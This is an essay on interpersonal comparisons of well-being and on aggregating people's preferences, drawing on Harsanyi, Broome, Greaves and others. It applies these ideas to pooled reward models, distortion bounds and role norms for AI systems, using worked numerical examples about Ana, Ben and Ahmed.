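Five of the seven observers put Ana above Ben, five put Ben above Ahmed, and four put Ahmed above Ana, so following the majority on each pair produces a cycle. The order Ana, Ben, Ahmed has 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 disagreements with the observers, and every other order has at least 10. The rule therefore ranks Ana above Ahmed, although four of the seven observers think Ahmed is better off. If Ben had been left out, the rule would have ranked Ahmed above Ana. Giving up the condition allows this odd result, in which the comparison between Ana and Ahmed depends on what people think of Ben.

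Greaves and Lederman offer this rule only as a starting point, because it ignores how much better one life is than another. They are less keen on the Borda rule, which gives each life points for its position in every observer's ranking. They argue that if positions in a ranking matter that much, one could use positions in people's ordinary preferences and do without extended preferences.

### Whether leaving desires for preferences was the mistake

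Using positions is one of two alternatives that Greaves and Lederman sketch at the end of their case against extended preferences. A related method scores each person's best alternative 1 and their worst 0. If the car and the bus are the only alternatives, Ahmed and Ben each lose 1 by taking the bus, however little Ben minds it. If walking is also possible, the bus scores 0.4 for Ahmed and 0.75 for Ben, based on the gambles they accepted earlier. Ahmed now loses 0.6 and Ben only 0.25, so adding an option that neither man would take has broken the tie. One could avoid this by including every possible alternative, but it isn't clear where the list would end. The method also assumes that the difference between the best and worst possible lives is equally large for everyone.

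The other alternative is to go back to desires. Theories of well-being that only count satisfied desires give a good job and a new bicycle equal weight, since each satisfies one desire, even if the person cares far more about the job. The usual remedy is to replace desires with preferences, so that the job counts for more because the person ranks it higher. But a place in Ana's ranking can't be compared with a place in Ben's, whereas we might be able to compare the strength of their desires. We do say that one child wants an extra scoop of ice cream more than another child does.

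Greaves and Lederman therefore suggest that there may be basic facts about how strongly people desire things, and about how much they prefer one thing to another, which don't reduce to anyone's ranking. Strength of desire would let us compare levels, and strength of preference would let us compare units. They say that hardly anyone has explored this alternative and that it seems as likely to succeed as the one based on rankings, but they don't conclude that leaving desires for preferences was a mistake. They also admit that the remark about the children may really be about how much each child prefers having the scoop to not having it.

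Harsanyi's distinction between senses of "stronger" makes it look harder to compare the strength of different people's desires. It seems possible that one person feels a desire more intensely than another, and researchers might find ways to measure this. But as Jack's craving for cigarettes showed, intensity can differ from preference. The sense of "stronger" that matches preference depends on a choice between one's own desires, and Jack never has to choose between satisfying his own desire and satisfying Ben's. A useful measure would have to be comparable between people and also agree with their preferences, which intensity often doesn't.

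### Rough comparisons

Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argues that rough comparisons are enough for many decisions, such as whether to move wealth from the extremely rich to the extremely poor, or whether to quarantine a few people to protect millions from a deadly plague. Pivato imagines that Zara and everyone close to her are healthy and safe, while Juan and the people close to him are suffering in a concentration camp. Zara is better off on any theory of well-being, but if their circumstances were similar, it might be impossible to say which of them was happier.

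He credits the basic idea to Sen, who asked whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome could have outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. Sen allowed the rate of exchange between people's utilities to be uncertain within limits. Suppose one point of Ben's utility is worth between half a point and two points of Ahmed's. If Ahmed loses 6 points by taking the bus and Ben loses 2, Ben's loss is worth between 1 and 4 of Ahmed's points, so Ahmed loses more whichever rate within the limits is used. If Ben loses 4 points instead, his loss is worth between 2 and 8 of Ahmed's, so it is undecided who loses more.

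Pivato starts with how people compare their own past, present and future selves. A woman may remember that she enjoyed playing the piano less as a teenager than she does now, although her personality has changed since then. People who consider therapy, education or an addictive drug are choosing between future selves with different attitudes. If people can make these comparisons, Pivato argues, they can probably make some comparisons with other people too. In his mathematical model, each person can make reliable judgements only about people with similar minds, but if these local judgements are consistent, they combine into comparisons between very different people. Ana might compare herself with her sister, her sister with a colleague, and so on until the chain reached a stranger.

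The woman's memory of the piano is better evidence than the choice of an education, because someone choosing an education may be following her present values without comparing how well off her future selves would be. Ana did this when she took the job that suited her present weights. Also, if each comparison in the chain is only roughly right, the errors could add up by the time the chain reaches the stranger.

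### What a system could learn

A survey could collect extended preferences directly by describing pairs of lives, including the attitudes of the people who live them, and asking respondents which life they would rather face. This would test Harsanyi's expectation that observers mostly agree. He would have some support if academics and bankers ranked Olga's life and Neil's in the same way, but the results would favour Broome if each group preferred the life that resembled its own. Researchers could also pair the same job with different attitudes, to check that respondents weren't just imagining themselves in it. Agreement would still be weak evidence about lives that few respondents understand, such as a monk's.

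A reward model could learn to predict these answers the same way it learns to predict which chatbot reply people prefer. But developers would have to keep track of who gave each answer. A single model trained on the answers of a hundred people like Olga and ten like Neil would mostly reproduce Olga's low opinion of banking, and its developers might mistake that opinion for a finding about how well off bankers are.

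Predicting satisfaction is closer to Harsanyi's route through the laws of psychology. People could rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10, and a model could learn to predict the ratings from their circumstances and attitudes. Broome's trick of dividing the formula wouldn't work here, because the model has to predict the ratings themselves, not just the order of someone's choices. But Ahmed's 7 may not mean the same as Ben's, which is the problem of measurement invariance again. People's mistakes also affect their ratings, as Ron's mistakes would affect his, but Harsanyi wanted to compare informed satisfaction, which nobody can observe by introspection.

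Ratings may also measure feelings more than preferences. Greaves and Lederman agree with a reviewer that Harsanyi himself sometimes wrote as if satisfaction were something people feel. Freud, for example, might have given a low rating to a day without painkillers and still preferred it to a day when he couldn't think.

The simplest source of extended preferences is a single observer, such as Clara, a developer, or a language model asked which life it would choose. One observer with consistent preferences avoids the Spinelessness Theorem, since there are no other observers' preferences to combine. But the result is only that observer's view. Ahmed and Ben might accept Clara's view because she knows them both and wishes them well. Millions of users have no such reason to accept the view of a developer or a language model. The model's view would also depend on whose judgements went into its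 training.

None of these methods measures well-being itself, so a system should treat their results as evidence and act on a comparison only when they agree by a wide margin. They would presumably agree about Zara and Juan, but may well not about Ahmed and Ben. In that case, the system would do better to give both men the information it has, including that Ahmed hopes to see his daughter before bedtime. Ben, who likes station cafés, might then offer to take the bus.

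## Combining the preferences of many people

Ben can offer to take the bus because he and Ahmed know each other, but many systems have to decide for people who will never meet. Suppose a town has room for one new employer, and a planning system must choose between the firm that offers job A and the firm that offers job B. Ana and Ben will both work for whichever firm comes. The obvious way to choose is to add up their scores for each job.

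| | Job A | Job B |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6.5 | 5.2 |
| Ben | 4.5 | 6.8 |
| Sum | 11.0 | 12.0 |
| Ana's scores times three | 19.5 | 15.6 |
| New sum | 24.0 | 22.4 |

B wins with the original scores, but A wins if we multiply Ana's scores by three, or by any number above 2.3/1.3 (about 1.77). Tripling her scores changes none of her choices, even between gambles, so we can't tell from her choices for herself which scores are right.

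The system can't avoid comparing Ana's interests with Ben's. If it picks B, it treats Ben's interest in B as at least as important as Ana's interest in A, whether or not anyone wrote that down. One choice reveals little about how it weighs their interests, but if it makes many such choices consistently, it will act as if it traded them off at a fixed rate.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Harsanyi proved a theorem to this effect in 1955. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states it for a fixed population and a set of outcomes, together with all the gambles over those outcomes. It has three premises:

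- What is better or worse for each person follows the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice between gambles.
- What is better or worse overall follows the same axioms.
- If one option is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

It follows that the overall ranking is a ranking by the sum of people's utilities, provided we scale each person's utilities suitably.

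If two options are equally good for Ana and equally good for Ben, the third premise makes them equally good overall, so the overall score can depend only on Ana's score and Ben's score. Ana's score for a fair coin toss between two options is the average of her scores for those options, and the same is true of Ben's score and the overall score. The function that combines Ana's and Ben's scores into the overall score must therefore preserve averages, which makes it a weighted sum of the two scores plus a constant.

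The theorem doesn't supply the weights. A system that counts Ana's original scores once and one that counts them three times both satisfy all the premises, but they choose different firms. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* notes that the original theorem allowed some people to count for more than others, but that Harsanyi thought equal weights needed no further ethical assumption. He also argued for equal weights by imagining an impartial observer who chooses as if they had an equal chance of being anyone. Equal chances still don't fix the units, which would have to come from the observer's extended preferences. Rawls thought people in this position would protect whoever is worst off, but his rule also depends on the units. With the original scores, it selects B, where the lower score is 5.2 rather than 4.5. If we halve Ana's scores, it selects A.

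Critics have also questioned the premises. If A and B had equal sums, many people would think it fairer to toss a coin than to pick B, but under the second premise the toss can't be better than both A and B. The third premise causes problems when people are misinformed. If every pneumonia patient prefers the useless drug because of a rumour, a system that respects unanimity must prefer it too. Greaves cites Mongin and d'Aspremont, who argue that we should defer to people on their own tastes but not on their factual beliefs. Harsanyi can answer this objection by applying the theorem to informed preferences.

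### Whether the sum measures well-being

Utilitarians want to maximise total well-being, whereas the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem represent rankings of gambles. Sen and the economist John Weymark object that Harsanyi gave no reason to think the two are the same quantity. Broome calls this "the standard objection", according to *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*.

Suppose well-being comes in definite amounts *w*, but people are cautious and choose between gambles as if maximising the expected value of √*w*. One policy would give Ana and Ben 4 units each. Another would give Ana 9 and Ben none. The second produces more total well-being (9 against 8), so a utilitarian should favour it. But Harsanyi's sum adds up the utilities √*w*, and it is higher under the first policy (2 + 2 = 4 against 3 + 0 = 3). His theorem would then support a rival of utilitarianism that gives extra weight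 to the worse off.

Greaves replies that there may be no such definite amounts. Before decision theory, she argues, people used words such as "well-being" to rank lives as better or worse, but their usage did not settle how large the differences between those lives were. Both *w* and √*w* fit the same ranking. If so, Harsanyi made a vague word precise in one reasonable way and showed that utilitarianism, read in that way, follows from his premises, without confusing two quantities. Greaves tentatively concludes that "well-being" was vague in this respect, and regards the dispute as one about words.

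This is a good defence of Harsanyi, but the choice still matters to a designer, because Ben gets four units or none depending on which numbers the system adds. If ordinary usage allows both possibilities, someone has to choose between them. Also, Greaves's argument is about the scale within one person's life, so it doesn't help decide whether Ana's scores should count once or three times.

### The exchange rate in a pooled reward model

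Developers of language models usually fit a single reward model to comparisons from many people, rather than adding up each person's scores. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe this model as the utility function of a "mythical user". They assume that each real user chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, with the difference in utility multiplied by β, which measures how reliably choices follow utilities.

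Suppose 60 percent of users prefer answer *x* to answer *y* by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other 40 percent prefer *y* by 1. If each user's less preferred answer is worth 0, the average utility of *x* is 0.06 and that of *y* is 0.40. When β is 10, the first group picks *x* only 73 percent of the time, while the second almost always picks *y*, so *y* wins 56 percent of comparisons. When β is 30, the first group picks *x* 95 percent of the time and *x* wins 57 percent. The reward model then gives *x* the higher score, although *y* is much better on average.

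People choose more accurately in the second case, but the result is worse because slight preferences look almost as firm as strong ones. A preference ten times as strong affects the totals about 2.2 times as much when β is 10, but only 1.1 times as much when β is 30. No developer chose these ratios, which determine how much one person's strong preference counts against another person's slight one.

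The other hidden weight is the number of comparisons each person supplies. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, assume that everyone's utility is a weighted sum of shared features and that users ask the same mix of questions as in training. They prove that a pooled model then has the same average effect on each person's welfare as a model that answers each question by picking one of the raters at random and following that rater's choice.

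Suppose Ana supplies three quarters of the comparisons between A and B and Ben supplies the rest, and each always chooses the job they prefer. The model will choose A three quarters of the time, compared with half the time for a coin toss. A offers 4 more points than B for work and 5 fewer for family, so the model gives an average of 0.25 × 4 = 1 more point for work and 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 fewer for family than the coin toss would. Wojtowicz and colleagues call this pair, (1, −1.25), the model's impact. Multiplying it by each person's weights gives Ana a gain of 0.7 − 0.375 = 0.325 and Ben a loss of 0.875 − 0.3 = 0.575. The model favors A because Ana answered more questions, even though Ben loses more than she gains. If the developers trained the system always to take the option with the higher score, it would choose A every time.

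### How far pooled comparisons can fall short

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by "distortion", the best achievable average utility divided by the average that a method achieves. In the example with β at 30, choosing *x* gives a distortion of 0.40/0.06, or about 6.7. They prove that if each user makes only one comparison, every method has cases in which its distortion is at least about

(β/2) × (1 + e<sup>−β</sup>)/(1 − e<sup>−β</sup>).

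The highest possible average utility can be 1.08 times what the best method achieves when β is 1, 2.5 times when β is 5 and 5.0 times when β is 10. So when β is 5, even the best method may achieve only about 39 percent of the highest possible average. Adding more users doesn't help, because populations with different utilities can produce the same comparisons.

Nash learning from human feedback does reach this limit. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats in head-to-head comparisons. Suppose five of seven users prefer *a* to *b*, five prefer *b* to *c*, and four prefer *c* to *a*. The method gives *a* and *c* three times in seven each, and *b* one time in seven. When β is large, the worst-case distortion of ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback is at least about twice the minimum. If developers also keep the trained model close to the original one, as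 they usually do, the ordinary method's worst-case distortion grows exponentially with β, while that of the Nash method does not. But the Nash method can't detect strength of preference either, so with only *x* and *y* to choose from and β at 30, it would pick *x* too.

These results assume a way of comparing utilities between people. Gölz and colleagues put everyone's utilities on the same scale from 0 to 1 and give everyone the same β, so a user who answers consistently counts as caring more than one who answers hastily. If that assumption is right, the theorems show how far a method can fall short of the best average utility.

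Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted preferences to real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. Following a randomly chosen person's preferences lost only a limited part of the best possible total, because these datasets did not contain the worst-case pattern, in which a few people with very strong preferences oppose a large, nearly indifferent majority.

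A system that knows something about its users can do better by giving them different answers. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) imagine two equally large groups, where one values only the first answer and the other values only the second. Any single mixture of answers has an average utility of 0.5, but giving each group its favourite achieves 1. Their method meets the limit of Gölz and colleagues for many overlapping groups at once, comparing each group's result with the best single mixture for that group. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for the Nash method. Coffee is a favourable case because giving one person a different coffee doesn't affect what anyone else drinks.

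### Preferences about other people's lives

Harsanyi leaves external preferences out of the social sum, even if they are part of a person's own utility function. BLTC Research's *Preference* explains that the philosopher Ronald Dworkin defined an external preference as one about what other people do or get, and a personal preference as one about what I do or get. Dworkin wanted to ignore external preferences to avoid double counting, which was also Ng's worry about the mother and her daughter.

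This exclusion can change the result. Ben prefers B by 2.3 points. Suppose that 1.2 of those points come from his opinion that Ana works too hard and ought to have a job like B. Without them, he prefers B by only 1.1 points. Ana prefers A by 1.3, so A now wins on the original scores.

A learner could not discover this from Ben's choice between the firms, since he picks B either way. It could instead ask him to compare two situations in which his own job is the same and only Ana's differs. If he prefers one, he seems to have an external preference. But he may just want to see more of Ana, which is a personal preference about his own friendships. To check, the learner would need to ask about another pair of situations in which they spend equal time together, and perhaps more pairs after that.

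Some preferences don't fit either category well. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) has a separate heading for personal preferences that rest on external ones. For example, a man who doesn't want to work beside immigrants has a preference about his own workplace, but only because of his attitude to them. Even a learner that knew his motives perfectly could not work out from them whether to count this preference, so someone has to decide that first.

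Human feedback already mixes these types of preference. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, distinguish welfare preferences, which concern a person's own life, from all-things-considered preferences, which include moral views. Users may say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories and still think it should not do so. When raters judge whether an answer is harmful, they are often thinking about its effects on others, so removing all external preferences from the data would remove many safety judgements. It seems better to keep harm ratings as evidence about the people who might be harmed than to count them as the raters' own wishes.

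*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) raises the broader difficulty that a preference ranking does not show the reasons behind it. Someone who puts career before relationships ranks the options the same way whether they are ambitious or under social pressure. Methods for cleaning up preferences therefore need an outside standard, such as a view of what counts as an authentic choice. A learner could collect evidence about whether Ben's preference meets that standard, but it could not get the standard from his ranking.

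### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would give up the sum of people's preferences as a target. They argue that people can't always compare their own options, let alone other people's, that no central planner could compute the best outcome for humanity, and that no developer has an incentive to build an impartial planner. They propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles, which the people affected would negotiate. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road. An assistant would help its user make an informed choice, admit when neither option is clearly better, and refuse to directly harm others. In their view, developers already do something like this when they ask raters which answer is more helpful or truthful, since such questions are about a standard rather than what the rater wants in life.

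In the town, people might agree that the planning system must hear everyone, publish its reasons and take no money from either firm. Ana and Ben could accept all of this and still disagree about the firm, but they could also bargain. Suppose the system must choose the working hours too. Compared with tossing a coin for each decision, early shifts would raise Ana's score by 1 point and lower Ben's by 0.4, while firm B would lower Ana's by 0.65 and raise Ben's by 1.15. If they accept both, Ana gains 0.35 and Ben gains 0.75. Ana would still gain if her scores were trebled, by 1.05, so the bargain doesn't require an exchange rate between their scores.

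Such a bargain may not exist. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a system could then follow norms that people would hypothetically agree to, or that people could use separate systems where their decisions hardly affect one another. They acknowledge that disagreement is more dangerous when one person's system seriously harms others. Hypothetical agreement also raises the problem of informed preferences again, because someone has to predict what Ana would accept.

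Comparisons between people are also still needed. One test that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss, from Scanlon's moral theory, is whether anyone could reasonably reject a standard. Whether Ana's objection to B is reasonable seems to depend partly on how much Ben would lose under A. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept some comparisons like this. For instance, one person's wish to avoid severe illness should count for more than another's dislike of wearing a mask. They insist only that such judgements need a moral justification that utility theory can't provide. Role norms therefore make comparisons fewer and rougher, which is an advantage because rough comparisons are the most reliable.

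People can agree on norms without sharing basic desires, and it sometimes helps if their desires differ. If one of two settlers on an island wants only fish and the other wants only timber, they can quickly agree on how to divide the island. If both want to rule it, they share a desire but might never agree.

But the settlers can negotiate for themselves, whereas the norms for a widely used AI system must also protect millions of people who take no part in the negotiations, in situations nobody has foreseen. A rule against harm is of little use until someone specifies what counts as harm. For a stranger, the best guess is something like injury, poverty, isolation or loss of freedom, all of which frustrate desires on Harsanyi's list. Creatures that didn't mind injury would gain nothing from a rule against it, so they would have no reason to give anything up in return. Norms written in advance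 for strangers therefore seem to rely on shared basic desires, though a broad and incomplete list may be enough.

### Rules that need less comparison

A designer who has no defensible exchange rate can look for rules whose results don't depend on one. Some of these rules work as follows for Ana and Ben when the only decision is about the firm.

| Rule | Result | Same result if Ana's scores treble? |
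|---|---|---|
| Add the scores | B | No |
| Take a majority vote | Tie | Yes |
| Follow one person, picked at random | A or B, with equal chances | Yes |
| Leave nobody worse off than a coin toss would | Coin toss | Yes |
| Require at least 4 points each for work and family | B | Yes |

Voting also gives people no reason to exaggerate. If a system adds up the scores that people report, Ana can get firm A by tripling hers. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that nobody can gain by misreporting if the system uses only which side each person takes on each question, and if extra support for a side never counts against it. Picking a person at random also has this property. But both rules ignore how much people care. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a random pick can lose almost all of the best achievable total when a small group has a great deal at stake. Someone must also decide who gets a vote.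 Developers already do this when they recruit raters, usually without saying so.

Guaranteed minimums protect people who have a lot at stake. Wojtowicz and colleagues maximise total welfare on the condition that nobody falls below a floor, which amounts to giving extra weight to people who otherwise would. They calculated the effects for 2,387 people who rated chatbot answers. Without a floor, both the pooled model and the model with the highest total welfare left some of these people worse off than random choices would have. A floor prevented losses below its level, but average welfare fell as the floor rose. Most of that fall came from protecting the preferences of a small number of people.

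Whether a floor requires comparisons between people depends on how the designer defines it. Floors such as "no worse than a coin toss" and "no more than a tenth below the best you could get" use only each person's own scale. Making the worst-off person as well off as possible requires comparing people to identify who is worst off. Maximising the total above any floor also requires a way to convert between people's scales.

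A minimum can instead apply to each basic desire. For jobs A, B and C, with work and family scores of (8, 3), (4, 8) and (3, 2), a minimum of 3 on each score excludes only C, a minimum of 4 leaves only B, and a minimum of 5 excludes all three. This method doesn't require knowing how much weight each person gives to work and family, but whoever sets the minimum may effectively be choosing the job. It suits desires that nearly everyone has and that researchers can measure independently, such as health and physical safety. People should be free to decline what the minimum guarantees, as Freud declined painkillers. If a town can't afford everyone's minimum, the system has to rank people's shortfalls by severity, which requires another interpersonal comparison.

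Personal models avoid many conflicts because they don't require a common choice. Halpern and colleagues describe three ways to use their small set of reward functions: show users several answers, let each user pick the model that suits them, or draw a model at random in proportion to the share of opinion it represents. They keep the set small because a model fitted exactly to one person could reinforce that person's biases. They also prove that developers can remove the reward functions that disagree most with the population while limiting the loss of accuracy.

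Common limits would then cover what one person's assistant may do to other people. Ben's assistant could recommend jobs with short hours and Ana's could recommend demanding ones, but neither could sabotage the other person's application. These limits apply to everyone, so people still have to settle them by a vote, a minimum or an agreement. Personal models also can't help choose a firm, since the town will get only one.
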